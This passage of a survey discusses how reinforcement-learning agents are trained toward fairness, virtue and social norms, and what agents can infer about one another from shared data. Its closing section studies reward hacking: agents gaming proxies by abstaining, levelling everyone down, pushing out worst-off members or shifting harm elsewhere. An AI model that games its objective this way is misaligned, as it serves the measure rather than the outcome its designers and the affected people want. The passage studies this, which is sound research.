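Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues propose training such agents in role-playing games like *Papers, Please*, where the player is an immigration officer who can take bribes to support a family. Suppose a bribe adds g to the officer's reward and the prior is to refuse 95% of bribes. With only two actions, the best probability of refusing is

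p = 0.95 − g/(2λ)

as long as this is not below zero. With λ = 10, the officer refuses 90% of bribes worth 1 but only 45% of bribes worth 10. The disposition therefore has a price, just like a value in a weighted sum. And because the penalty depends on overall frequencies, an officer offered bribes of different sizes could refuse the small ones and take the largest.

A designer can close this gap by setting a separate prior for each situation, as the same paper suggests. But that means deciding in advance how a virtuous agent would act in each one, which is very close to writing rules.

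There is a little evidence that the method works. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* describes a later test in a simplified game based on *Papers, Please*. The agent chose the virtuous action more often as λ increased, whatever the risk of arrest, and when λ was large it chose that action about as often as the prior did. The formula makes this result almost inevitable. The game had only one agent, so no other agent could react to its honesty, and the result does not show whether the habit would last if training continued without the penalty.

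### Virtues in a tragedy of the commons

*Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke, 2022) gives agents virtues that change with experience. A hundred agents live on a central island. Every day, each crosses one of four bridges to look for food, which grows on only one of the outer islands at a time. On one crossing in ten, the agent falls into the water. Agents can ask one another where the food is, call for rescue, or beg for food, and the agent they ask decides whether to help.

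Each agent has a number between −1 and 1 for each of three virtues: honesty, courage and generosity. The scale follows Aristotle's idea that a virtue lies between two extremes, so courage lies between cowardice and recklessness. An agent attempts a rescue if its courage is greater than the strength of the current, another random number between −1 and 1. After each decision, the agent strengthens or weakens the relevant virtue, depending on whether its score rose or fell. Stenseke tried several definitions of the score. In some runs, he also let agents copy the virtues of a "moral exemplar", a randomly chosen agent with the same kind of score and a higher total.

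The table gives the average deaths per day over ten runs, converted from Stenseke's death rate, which divides them by five:

| What raises an agent's score | Without exemplars | With exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| **No score and no learning** | 12.3 | – |
| **Selfish choices** | 15.2 | 20.4 |
| **Praise from other agents** | 11.1 | 11.4 |
| **A mixture of selfish and selfless choices** | 9.2 | 9.0 |

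Praise did only slightly better than no learning, by less than half the standard deviation of the runs without learning. Stenseke's explanation is that praise encourages recklessness and self-sacrifice. Recklessness leads to deaths in the simulation because a rescue always succeeds in the calmest water but always fails in the strongest current, and a failed attempt kills both agents. Rescues therefore save lives on average only when the current is below 0. If every agent had a courage of 0, rescues would save one life for every four agents that fell in. If every agent had a courage of 1 and always jumped in, the death toll would be the same as if nobody tried, because as many rescuers would die as agents were saved.

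Copying successful agents spreads whatever behaviour the score favours. Having exemplars to copy increased deaths in selfish populations, probably because the highest-scoring selfish agents helped least.

Stenseke denies that this is just outcome-based ethics with learning added, arguing that outcomes guide the training but the agent's character produces its actions. That is a fair description of the program, but the training still shaped that character according to a score Stenseke wrote. Each situation also calls on only one virtue, so the agents never face a conflict between, for example, honesty and generosity, which is the kind of case virtue ethics is supposed to handle well.

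### Approval that outlasts the approver

Another limitation of praise is that it stops when the other agents leave. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, tested this with an agent on a small grid. The agent receives a small penalty for each step forward, and a "caregiver" program gives it a reward of 0.4 whenever it reaches a green square. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver leaves. An ordinary agent soon stops going to the square, because it is still penalized for moving but no longer rewarded for getting there.

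In Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's solution, the agent learns a model of the caregiver's approval. While the caregiver is present, the agent records each situation, its action and the reward it received. A neural network learns to predict the reward from these records. Once the caregiver has gone, the network's predictions replace the missing rewards, and the agent keeps learning from them. An agent with this model kept reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

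The model also helped in unfamiliar situations. When agents trained on grids with one obstacle moved to grids with five, those that continued learning from their internal model did significantly better than those that kept their old policy, and about as well as agents with a real caregiver. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner had expected a result like this, because the model only has to evaluate one action at a time, whereas a policy has to produce a whole sequence of correct actions.

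They then tried a value that concerns someone else. A boulder blocked a second agent's path, and the caregiver rewarded the learner when the second agent reached its goal. After the caregiver left, learners with the internal model kept moving boulders out of the way on new grids, while learners without it stopped. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to producing an agent that helps when nobody is there to reward it.

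However, the agent depends on having an accurate model. When the researchers trained the model on a twelfth of the data, the agent's internal reward kept rising after the caregiver left, while the number of goals it reached fell. The agent had found a loop of movements that the model wrongly rewarded, and the caregiver was no longer there to correct it. More data would not fix every such mistake. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a caregiver might naturally reward the learner when it moves the boulder. The agent would then learn that moving boulders is the goal, whether or not it helps anyone.

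### Motives selected over generations

Designers who write social preferences such as envy and guilt by hand also have to find the right weights for them. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) left this to an evolutionary process. Each agent has a policy network, which chooses actions, and a very small reward network, which turns the recent rewards of all five players into an intrinsic reward. The agent learns from the sum of this intrinsic reward and the reward from its own apples. On a slower timescale, copies of the most successful reward networks, with small random changes, replace the least successful ones.

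The results depended on how the researchers defined success. When each agent had its own reward network and evolution selected networks by that agent's return, groups with randomly chosen members did no better in Cleanup than groups without reward networks, whose total return was about 0. In Harvest they did only moderately better. An agent motivated to clean the river lowers its own return, so evolution tends to remove that motive.

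Wang and colleagues then gave all five players in a game the same reward network and judged that network by the group's total return, while the policy networks still competed on individual returns. In both games, these groups performed about as well as agents with hand-written inequity aversion. Individual reward networks also worked if the researchers matched cooperative agents together, but such matching requires a reliable measure of how cooperative each agent is.

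The evolved motives differed between the games. In Cleanup, the network mostly made other agents' rewards rewarding in themselves. In Harvest, the motive was more complicated, with two large weights of opposite sign, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the network may have needed to guard against others taking too many apples. A designer might not have thought to use different motives for the two games, which is an argument for letting evolution find them.

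The designer still chose the group's total return as the test of success, and that test would favour populations like McKee and colleagues' altruists, which earned the most but shared it very unequally. In Wang and colleagues' results, equality was very high in Harvest but lower and less stable in Cleanup. A designer who wants fairness would have to select for it, and so would again have to choose between the Gini coefficient, the Hoover index and the other group measures.

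### Agents that pay one another

Agents can also change one another's rewards directly, while they are still learning. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game called Escape Room. In the two-player version, an agent gets a reward of 10 for leaving through a door, but the door opens only if the other agent pulls a lever and loses 1. Selfish agents never pull it. If the agent at the door gives the other more than 1 but less than 10 of its own reward, both gain.

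Adding a "give reward" action to an ordinary learner rarely works reliably, because a payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, usually several episodes later. Until then the payer sees only the cost. Yang and colleagues therefore give each agent a separate neural network that decides what to pay the others for their actions, and train it in four steps:

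1. The agents play an episode and pay one another.
2. Each agent updates its policy using its own rewards and the payments it received.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each payer calculates how slightly different payments would have changed the others' updates, and how those changes would have affected its own reward in the second episode. It adjusts its payments to increase that reward, minus their cost.

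In Escape Room, these agents came close to the best possible group totals, which are 9 with two players and 8 with three, while ordinary learners ended with negative totals. In a two-agent version of Cleanup, one agent specialised in cleaning while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they earned more than agents with inequity aversion and approached the total of a pair trained centrally to maximise their joint reward.

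This division of labour came entirely from self-interest, so it is doubtful that the agents learned a value at all. A self-interested agent has no reason to give another agent more reward than it needs to cooperate. In Escape Room, Yang and colleagues capped these rewards at 2 per action, while the agent at the door received 10. A near-perfect total reward is therefore not evidence that the agents shared it fairly.

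When each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma could reward the other, they learned to cooperate. When only one could give rewards, it rewarded the other for cooperating and then defected. Recipients in these experiments could not refuse a reward, and Yang and colleagues leave open how to stop an agent from using rewards to exploit others.

### Learning norms from punishment

Punishment can also teach agents what a group expects. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) placed agents in a world with many types of berry, one of them poisonous. A berry is normally worth 4 points, but starting 100 steps after an agent eats a poisonous one, each berry it eats is worth only 1. The delay makes it very hard for the agent to work out which berry caused the loss.

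In one condition, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate one looked a different colour to the others, and any agent that punished it gained 15 points, while the offender lost 35. An agent that punished an innocent one lost 20. The taboo helped the agents because the punishment came much sooner than the poison's effects.

The researchers then added a "silly rule", a taboo on a harmless berry. With both rules in place, agents learned to punish and to comply faster and more reliably than with the useful rule alone, and they did better in the middle stages of training. Köster and colleagues had expected the extra rule to help because it gives agents more practice at recognizing and punishing violations. However, the environment defined both taboos and rewarded agents for enforcing them, so the experiment does not show how a group comes to have one rule rather than another.

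Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, trained agents without ready-made rules. Whenever one agent has a chance to punish another, every agent receives a record of what the potential punisher saw and whether it punished. Each agent uses these records to train a classifier that predicts whether the group would disapprove of what the agent sees. The agent then gets a small intrinsic reward for punishing when the classifier predicts disapproval, and a penalty, twice as large in the main experiments, for punishing when it doesn't. This formula gives agents a motive to punish what the group punishes, but doesn't define good behaviour.

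One of the test games has 16 agents and berries of three colours. Berries of each colour grow faster when they make up a larger share of all the berries, so the group does best by planting only one colour. Half of the agents get double reward from red berries and the other half from green, and no agent prefers blue. Planting also takes time that an agent could spend eating. With the classifier, groups more often settled on one colour and earned more in total, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. Agents punished one another about as often as they did without the classifier, so the improvement must have come from whom they punished.

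Some of these groups settled on blue. If the agents happened to plant slightly more blue early in training, and punished those who did not, the classifiers learned this pattern and the agents reinforced it. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that in some games their method might produce only harmful or deeply unfair norms. They see this as an advantage for modelling human societies, where such norms are common, but it is a serious problem for a designer who wants agents to learn fairness.

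The method also worked best when the researchers stopped training the classifiers after an early period. In a variant of Cleanup, groups whose classifiers kept learning earned more at first, but their returns then fell quickly. Vinitsky and colleagues are not certain why. One possibility is that the classifiers forgot how to classify free riding once it had become rare. Another is that agents trying out random actions still occasionally hit others who were cleaning, and the classifiers learned from this that the group disapproved of cleaning.

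## What agents should be able to see of one another

An agent can't aim for an equal share without some information about what the others have. Sharing that information harms nobody in a simulation, but if the agents stand in for real households, an hourly record of energy use can show when people are asleep, at work or on holiday.

Researchers have made different choices about what agents can see of one another. Hughes and colleagues let every agent see every other agent's recent rewards. The smart grid system gives agents totals for the neighbourhood but keeps each building's own figures private. Vinitsky and colleagues keep rewards private but make punishments public.

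### The split in the smart grid

At every hour, each building in the simulator receives these 11 observations, as EthicsAI defines them:

| Observation | Who sees it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| **Hour** | Everyone | The current hour |
| **Available energy** | Everyone | What the local plant can supply now |
| **Equity** | Everyone | How equal the buildings' comforts were in the previous hour, usually by the Hoover index |
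| **Energy loss** | Everyone | The share of the available energy that nobody used in the previous hour |
| **Autonomy** | Everyone | How far the buildings avoided the national grid |
| **Exclusion** | Everyone | The share of buildings with less than half the median comfort |
| **Well-being** | Everyone | The median comfort |
| **Over-consumption** | Everyone | The energy that buildings consumed beyond the local supply |
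| **Personal storage** | One building | How full its battery is |
| **Comfort** | One building | Its own comfort in the previous hour |
| **Payoff** | One building | Its gains and losses so far from trading with the national grid |

Scheirlinck and colleagues describe this split as a design choice to protect the privacy of the people whom such agents might one day represent.

Three of the shared observations describe comfort: equity, the median and exclusion. The median shows the overall level of comfort, which equity doesn't measure. Exclusion shows whether a few buildings are far behind the rest, which the median can't show.

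None of these figures identifies the building that is short of energy. The agents do not need to know, because a building that gives away energy returns it to the shared supply and never has to choose a recipient. In Harvest, an agent that wants to fine another for taking too many apples has to know which agent to fine. How much agents need to see therefore depends partly on what actions they can take.

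### How shared totals reveal private figures

In a small group, totals can give away the private figures behind them. Take the three households with comforts of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The richest knows its own comfort and sees a median of 0.6 and a Hoover index of 0.167. It can work out the rest in three steps:

1. With three households, the median is one household's actual comfort. It isn't the richest household's own, so one neighbour has exactly 0.6 and the other has at most 0.6.
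2. As the unknown comfort rises from 0 to 0.6, the Hoover index falls steadily from 0.33 to about 0.10, so only one value can produce an index of 0.167.
3. That value is 0.3, because the total is then 1.8 and 0.3 of it would have to change hands.

The household still doesn't know which neighbour has 0.6 and which has 0.3. The poorest household can do the same calculation.

The middle household has a harder time working out its neighbours' comforts because its own comfort is the median. Neighbours at 0.9 and 0.3 give an index of 0.167, but so do neighbours at 1.0 and 0.4. The exclusion figure is zero, which rules out any comfort below 0.3. The household can therefore infer that one neighbour is between 0.9 and 1.0 and the other is exactly 0.6 lower.

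The middle household can then get the missing information from its reward. Its equity reward is 0.08 and it sees an equality of 0.83 for the whole group, so the equality of its two neighbours must be 0.75. One neighbour must therefore have three times the comfort of the other, which fits 0.9 and 0.3 but not 1.0 and 0.4. A designer who wants to protect privacy has to consider the rewards as well as the observations.

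The problem shrinks as the group grows. In the group of 26 buildings, each agent has only a few figures from which to work out 25 unknown comforts. But if 25 of the buildings share their comforts with one another, the Hoover index leaves at most two possible values for the last one, on either side of the others' average, and the median will usually show which is right. A company that manages the agents for most of a street would be in this position without needing anyone else to share data.

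Differences in size also weaken the protection. When over-consumption jumps by more than the households and offices could account for, everyone can tell that the school is responsible.

### Who computes the reward

Even if the shared figures revealed nothing, someone would still have to calculate them. Chaput and colleagues compute the equity reward from every building's comfort. The program that runs the simulated neighbourhood does this, but in a real neighbourhood the energy supplier or a local operator probably would. The split therefore protects households from one another but not from the supplier or operator. Whoever calculated the reward would also have to trust the comfort figures, since a household that reports its own comfort could misreport it.

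Jiang and Lu's fairness method reduces the need for an operator, because the agents estimate the group's average among themselves. Cryptographic protocols can also compute a total without revealing the individual inputs. Neither approach stops agents in a group of three from using an accurate total to infer something about the others' inputs.

### Sharing data only during training

One compromise is to let agents share information only during training. MADDPG, an extension of DDPG to several agents, works this way. Each agent keeps its own network for choosing actions, but a central network evaluates those actions using every agent's observations, actions and rewards. After training, the designer freezes the networks and each agent acts only on its own observations.

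Chaput and colleagues did not want this for their own algorithm, QSOM, because agents that keep adapting to new values never finish training and would have to go on sharing data. They included MADDPG in their experiments to see how much performance agents give up for privacy. These are the average scores for the 26-building group with the simpler, daily pattern of needs:

| Algorithm | Pools data during training | Equity | Over-consumption |
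|---|---|---|---|
| **QSOM** | No | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| **DDPG** | No | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| **MADDPG** | Yes | 0.56 | 0.52 |

MADDPG scored lowest of the four algorithms tested on every reward and in every setting. At first sight, privacy seems not to hurt performance and even to improve it.

The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because QSOM and MADDPG differ in far more than the data they use. QSOM uses a table and two small maps, while MADDPG uses neural networks. DDPG is a closer match for MADDPG, and it did almost as well as QSOM without pooling any data. But it is hard to see why extra information would be harmful in itself, since a network can learn to ignore irrelevant inputs.

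A more likely explanation is that it is hard to learn from so many inputs. With 11 observations and six action settings for each of 26 buildings, the central network has at least 442 inputs, compared with 17 for a DDPG agent's own evaluating network. The score is an average over the whole run, so an algorithm that learns slowly scores badly even if it ends up with a good policy.

Tuning may also have affected the results. The researchers chose each algorithm's settings using yearly needs and the reward that changes twice, then kept those settings for everything else. A reward that changes partway through is an awkward test for a method designed to be trained once and then frozen. After tuning, MADDPG's action networks had a learning rate 20 times DDPG's, and its actions had less than a fifth as much random noise.

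All the algorithms also received the same eight shared observations, so the results can't show whether agents need the equity or over-consumption figures. A direct test would train QSOM once with the equity figure and once without it. Neither of the paper's two rounds of experiments did this.

### What each method needs to know

The methods in earlier sections make very different demands:

| Method | What it needs to know | Who needs to know it |
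|---|---|---|
| **Inequity aversion** | Each agent's recent rewards | Every agent, at every step |
| **Social value orientation** | The average reward of the other agents | Whoever computes the agent's reward |
| **Equity reward in the smart grid** | Every building's comfort | Whoever computes the reward |
| **Jiang and Lu's fairness reward** | The group's average reward over time | Every agent, as an estimate |
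| **Learning norms from punishment** | Each chance to punish, what the potential punisher saw, and what it did | Every agent |

With inequity aversion, an agent needs to know each of the others' scores, because envy and guilt depend on individual gaps. Suppose an agent has 6 points and the other two have 10 and 2. It is 4 behind one and 4 ahead of the other, so it is penalized for both envy and guilt. If it knew only that the others average 6, it would see no inequality. Social value orientation needs only that average, so it treats 10 and 2 the same as 6 and 6.

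Hughes and colleagues use the agents' smoothed rewards to calculate each agent's envy and guilt, and also include them in what it observes. They avoid using the group's total reward partly for privacy, but the smoothed rewards reveal more than that total would. Anyone who sees them at every step can reconstruct every individual reward. For example, suppose past rewards fade by a tenth at each step and an agent's running total goes from 5 to 5.5. The old total has shrunk to 4.5, so the agent must have just gained 1 by eating an apple.

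In these experiments, the totals always affected the inequity-averse agents' rewards and were always visible to them, so the results don't show how much the agents gained from seeing the totals. An agent that couldn't see them would still be penalized for being ahead, but would have to work out from the map around it when to expect a penalty.

### Fairness over time needs a memory

Many judgments of fairness depend on the past as well as on what agents can see in the present. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of sharing 24 doughnuts among three children who eat them almost instantly. Nothing in the room shows who has had one, so whoever hands out the next doughnut has to remember who got the earlier ones. Fairness here is non-Markovian, meaning the current state alone doesn't contain enough information to judge it.

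A designer also has to decide when to check. In another of their examples, a programme has 80,000 doses of vaccine for two countries, A and B. Shipping everything to A first is cheaper, but B then waits two months. The table measures equality as 1 minus the Hoover index of the doses delivered so far:

| End of month | A first: doses to A and B | Equality | Equal shipments: doses to A and B | Equality |
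|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 and 0 | 0.50 | 10,000 and 10,000 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 40,000 and 0 | 0.50 | 20,000 and 20,000 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 40,000 and 20,000 | 0.83 | 30,000 and 30,000 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 40,000 and 40,000 | 1.00 | 40,000 and 40,000 | 1.00 |

The plans are equally good under what Alamdari and colleagues call long-term fairness, which is measured only at the end. One form of periodic fairness averages monthly scores, which gives the first plan 0.71 and the second 1. A designer can also tie the checks to events, such as the delivery of each million doses.

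The problem also arises outside toy examples. COVAX, the programme that distributed COVID-19 vaccines internationally, aimed to have participating countries progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm took past deliveries as an input.

Adding a record of past shares to the observation solves the problem in principle. The state then contains everything the fairness score depends on, so the agent can use an ordinary learning algorithm. The smart grid's agents see the previous hour's equality and their own comfort but have no such record, so a reward for equal comfort over a week would look partly random to them.

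A complete record grows without limit, however. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, compare a simple running sum with one in which the past fades:

Zᵢ(t) = γₚ Zᵢ(t − 1) + uᵢ(t)

Here uᵢ(t) is the reward agent i receives at time t, and γₚ is the fraction of the previous total carried into each step. The total counts all rewards equally when γₚ = 1 and only the current reward when γₚ = 0. For any value below 1, the total cannot exceed the largest possible reward divided by 1 − γₚ.

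A fading record has far fewer possible values than a complete one. Suppose comfort runs from 0 to 1 and the agent stores each total to the nearest 0.1. After a year of hourly records, a simple sum can take about 87,600 values per household. With γₚ = 0.9, the total stays below 10, so it can take only about 100. Three households together then have roughly a million possible combinations instead of 670 trillion. Kumar and Yeoh report that agents learned fair policies with the fading record, and that agents with the complete one failed as the task got longer.

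Kumar and Yeoh know of no earlier work that discounts the past to learn fair behaviour, but the smoothed rewards of Hughes and colleagues have exactly the same form. Kumar and Yeoh add a proof that the record stays bounded and an argument that forgetting can be fairer. If Alice has been alone for ten rounds when Bob arrives, a complete record gives everything to Bob until he has caught up, which penalizes Alice for a time when he wasn't there to share with.

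Forgetting can also erase a legitimate claim. With γₚ = 0.9 and hourly updates, an hour without heating counts for only 8% of its original weight a day later, so a household that was cold yesterday has almost no priority today. A γₚ of 0.99 would preserve 79% of the claim, but the totals could then reach 100. Designers should choose γₚ based on how long a claim ought to last, not only on what makes learning easy.

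### Making punishments public instead

Vinitsky and colleagues point out that most methods that reliably get agents to cooperate in these games require public rewards, and they give three reasons to avoid this. A designer may want to change one agent's reward without disturbing the whole system. The reward may be a trade secret or contain someone's personal data. And the agents may share the environment with people, who can't broadcast how satisfied they are at each moment. A human driver can still honk at a car that cuts them off, and a self-driving car can learn from the honk.

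Their agents therefore learn from a public record of punishments. This keeps rewards private but exposes behaviour, because each entry identifies both agents and shows what the potential punisher saw, even if it chose not to punish. For traffic, the researchers imagine dashcams and microphones streaming to a database that every driver and car can consult. Many people would rather reveal a satisfaction score than be filmed whenever another car is near. In a neighbourhood energy grid, households would have to see a neighbour's consumption to disapprove of it, and the simulator's designers set out to prevent them from seeing it.

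Of the studies discussed here, the same paper tests visibility most directly. It uses a version of Cleanup with two types of pollution, in which apples grow only if the agents concentrate on cleaning the same type. Each agent trained its classifier on all the group's chances to punish in the standard condition, but only on those it had observed itself in the private condition. Over ten runs of each, agents in the private condition earned more than agents without a classifier, but less than agents in the standard condition.

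In this game, the agents could learn a useful norm without a public database, though they did less well than with one. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that agents with private records had too few examples to learn from. If so, the gap might shrink with longer training. But an agent that learns only from its own encounters might also get a distorted picture, for example if it spends all its time in the orchard and never sees how the group treats cleaners. Giving the private learners as many examples as the public ones would separate the two explanations. The experiment also varied only what agents knew about punishment, so it doesn't show how much they need to know about one another's welfare.

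### Inferring how others are doing

People usually judge how others are doing from their behaviour, without seeing a score. An agent could do the same, but actions are ambiguous. A household that leaves energy in the local supply may need very little, or it may need more and be holding back for its neighbours.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to separate these explanations. They assume that each agent in a group of n acts on

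Rᵢ = rᵢ + [λᵢ/(n − 1)] Σ rₖ

where rᵢ is what the agent wants for itself, the sum runs over what the others want for themselves, and λᵢ is its level of altruism. A selfish agent has a λ of 0, and one that is willing to harm the others has a negative λ.

To separate an agent's altruism from its own rewards, Villin and Dimitrakakis observe the same agent in different groups. If a household takes more energy after moving to a street where nobody else needs any, its earlier restraint was probably for its neighbours' sake. They prove that observing each agent in two groups is enough to determine its altruism exactly, and its own rewards up to a constant, provided the change of group alters the effects of its actions enough. The proof also assumes that the agents' behaviour has settled into an equilibrium.

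In randomly generated three-player games, their best method estimated altruism with an error of 0.024, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. When it saw only one group, with the same total amount of data, the error was 0.352. They also tested a simulated kitchen where two of three slightly antisocial chefs work each shift. Using the inferred rewards, they built an artificial partner with an adjustable level of altruism. This partner benefited its colleague almost as much as one that knew the colleague's true rewards. With an existing method that learned from only one pair of chefs, raising the partner's intended altruism didn't help the colleague and sometimes made things worse, evidently because the partner had misread what the colleague wanted.

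Watching an agent can reveal its rewards only up to a constant, because adding 5 to every reward it could receive wouldn't change its behaviour. This is harmless for an altruist, which only needs to know which actions help the other agent more. But an agent that feels envy or guilt has to know who is ahead, and that depends on the constant. A designer who wanted to use inferred rewards for fairness would therefore have to impose a common scale, as Villin and Dimitrakakis did in their experiments by setting all rewards between 0 and 1.

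Inference is also a doubtful way to protect privacy. In the three-player games, each method received 200 recordings of 1,000 steps that showed every agent's actions. A household has little privacy if all its actions are visible, even if its comfort is secret. The model also assumes that the agents being watched already know one another's rewards, so it suits an outside observer better than agents still learning about their neighbours.

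An empathy-based method would need less data. The agent applies its own reward function to what it sees happening to another agent. This should work in Cleanup and Harvest, where an apple gives every agent a reward of 1. It would fail in the berry-planting game of Vinitsky and colleagues, where agents have different favourite colours. An agent that prefers red would overestimate the reward a green-preferring neighbour gets from red berries and underestimate the reward it gets from green ones.

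### Blurred or delayed totals

A designer can also keep the shared totals but make them less precise. If the Hoover index were rounded to one decimal place, the three households would see 0.2. The richest household could then infer only that its poorest neighbour's comfort was between 0.14 and 0.36, even if it still saw the exact median. Because the equity reward also reveals comforts, the designer would have to blur the reward too.

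Blurring makes learning harder. In a group of 26, even a large change in one household's comfort may move the equality figure by only about 0.04. Rounding to one decimal place would usually hide this change both from the neighbours and from the household that has to learn from it.

Random noise works better in this respect because it averages out. If each hourly figure has a typical error of 0.1, the average of 100 of them has an error of about 0.01, so with enough experience an agent can still learn the usual effect of its actions. Its neighbours can average the figures too, so noise can hide one unusual evening but is much less effective at hiding a household's habits.

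Delaying the figures would make them less sensitive, since neighbours would learn that a house was empty last week rather than that it is empty now. But when Hughes and colleagues delayed a reward signal based on envy or guilt, its benefit disappeared. They didn't test delayed observations, which may do less harm. The smart grid's equity figure is already an hour old when agents see it, and they still learned to keep comfort equal. A day-old figure could help them learn which hours tend to be unequal, but it wouldn't help them respond to a shortage that had just begun.

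## How agents satisfy the measure without the value

An agent that observes the equality score and is rewarded for raising it will learn whatever raises it most easily. Sharing raises the score, but unfair behavior may raise it more easily, and the reward does nothing to discourage that. Scores for equality, comfort and over-consumption are all proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for values designers can't measure directly. An agent games a proxy when it scores well without serving the value the proxy stands for.

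When an agent satisfies the measure without the value, reinforcement-learning researchers usually call it reward hacking. People do this too. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings.

### How rarely a proxy is safe

Skalse and colleagues compare a proxy with the "true reward", which captures what the designer really wants. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

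J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

where J is the expected total of discounted rewards. In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. The definition does not ask whether an agent would actually make that change, because no one can reliably predict which policies a learning algorithm will pass through.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, it is safe as long as the robot makes a definite choice about each room, because no set of rooms then scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner.

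The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can randomize. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. This policy gives the owner 1.5 on average but scores only 0.5 on the proxy. Cleaning just the attic gives the owner 1 and scores 1 on the proxy, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

The paper's main theorem generalizes this. If an agent's action probabilities can vary freely, even within a small range, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The proof works because a policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, which makes each reward function like an evenly sloping hill. Unless the two hills slope in exactly the same direction, some change in policy goes up one and down the other. The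 problem remains even if the agent is limited to policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy, or to policies that are almost deterministic. Limiting the agent to a finite list of policies can avoid it, since every such list whose policies differ in behaviour allows at least one unhackable proxy that isn't just a copy of the true reward.

The theorem assumes a finite environment and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It therefore doesn't cover fairness over time unless the state includes a record of past shares. The proof also doesn't extend directly to a group of agents that act independently, because they can't produce every possible joint behaviour. It does apply to each agent separately if the others' policies stay fixed and the agent observes the whole state.

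A hackable proxy does not always lead to gaming. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", partly because it counts policies that no agent is likely to find. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built imperfect proxies for nine settings and found gaming in five. In some published cases the true reward rose with the proxy for much of training and then collapsed, so a designer who checked only the early results would have trusted the proxy.

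### Taking nothing

The simplest way to avoid taking too much is to take nothing. A neighbourhood that draws no energy never exceeds its supply, and an agent that stands still in Harvest never strips a patch. Neufeld and colleagues' car similarly obeys a rule against collisions by staying in the garage.

Chaput and colleagues warn that an agent could satisfy their over-consumption reward by abstaining, but their results show no sign of this. A neighbourhood that abstained completely would have scored 1 on restraint, while the highest average in any setting was 0.90. Their formula also rewards an agent slightly more for using spare energy than for leaving it, which makes abstention less attractive than it would be under a plain penalty for excess.

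Designers are most likely to miss abstention when they check only the value that the reward measures. If they check only for over-consumption, for example, a street with none looks like a success even if the houses are cold.

### Levelling down

In the earlier example of strict priority, three households with comforts of 0.1 score as perfectly equal and so beat a far more comfortable group with slightly unequal comforts. An agent can therefore game the combination of equality and average comfort by keeping every household equally uncomfortable.

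The simulator's equity reward can also keep households there. Suppose one of the three households raises its comfort from 0.1 to 0.2 without taking anything from the others. The group's equality falls from 1 to 0.83, while the equality of the other two is still 1, so the household's reward drops from 0 to −0.17. All three would have to improve together to avoid a penalty. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is stable under the equality reward for the same reason.

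Agents have levelled down in experiments. In one of Hughes and colleagues' small games, envious agents destroyed the other agent's apples without gaining any themselves. In McKee and colleagues' experiments, populations with a target of equal shares earned almost nothing in Cleanup, though poor tuning may have contributed. Chaput and colleagues' smart grid agents reached almost perfect equality, but the paper doesn't report comfort levels for those runs, so readers can't tell whether the buildings were equally comfortable or equally uncomfortable.

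Whether levelling down counts as gaming depends on what the designer values. The philosopher Derek Parfit used it as an objection to the view that equality is good in itself, because on that view a loss for the better-off is an improvement in one respect even when nobody gains. Some egalitarians accept this and reply that the outcome is still worse overall. A designer who agrees with them needs to measure something besides equality, such as average comfort or the comfort of the worst-off household.

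### Moving the harm elsewhere

An agent can also improve a measure by shifting the harm to something the measure leaves out. For example, the over-consumption reward does not count energy that households deliberately buy for their batteries. A household that wants 10 more units during a shortage could buy them for its battery and use them from there. Its over-consumption would fall by 10, but the 10 units would still come from the more polluting national grid. The purchase would show up in the simulator's autonomy figure, but none of the rewards in Chaput and colleagues' experiments uses that figure.

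A measure can also miss harm to people it doesn't count. If three households have comforts of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and the least comfortable one moves away, measured equality rises from 0.83 to 0.90. An agent that could influence who stays in the group would therefore have a reason to drive out its worst-off members. Something similar happened in Perolat and colleagues' commons game, where sustainability recovered largely because agents had learned to remove one another from play.

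Even when a measure includes everyone, it can undercount a severe harm to one person. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a traffic simulator in which the designer wants to minimize total travel time but rewards self-driving cars for the average speed of traffic. Suppose ten cars are all moving at 80 km/h and one blocks another at a junction. If the blocked car stops and the other nine speed up to 100 km/h, the average rises to 90 km/h. The blocked car's speed can't fall below zero, which limits how much it lowers the average, but its travel time grows for as long as it waits.

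Skalse and colleagues also discuss a result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who studied proxies that omit some of the features that determine the true reward. Under certain assumptions, including that each further improvement in a feature adds less reward and requires giving up more of the other features, optimizing such a proxy can make the true reward arbitrarily low. The agent keeps sacrificing the omitted features for ever smaller gains in the ones the proxy includes.

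### Choosing the right moment

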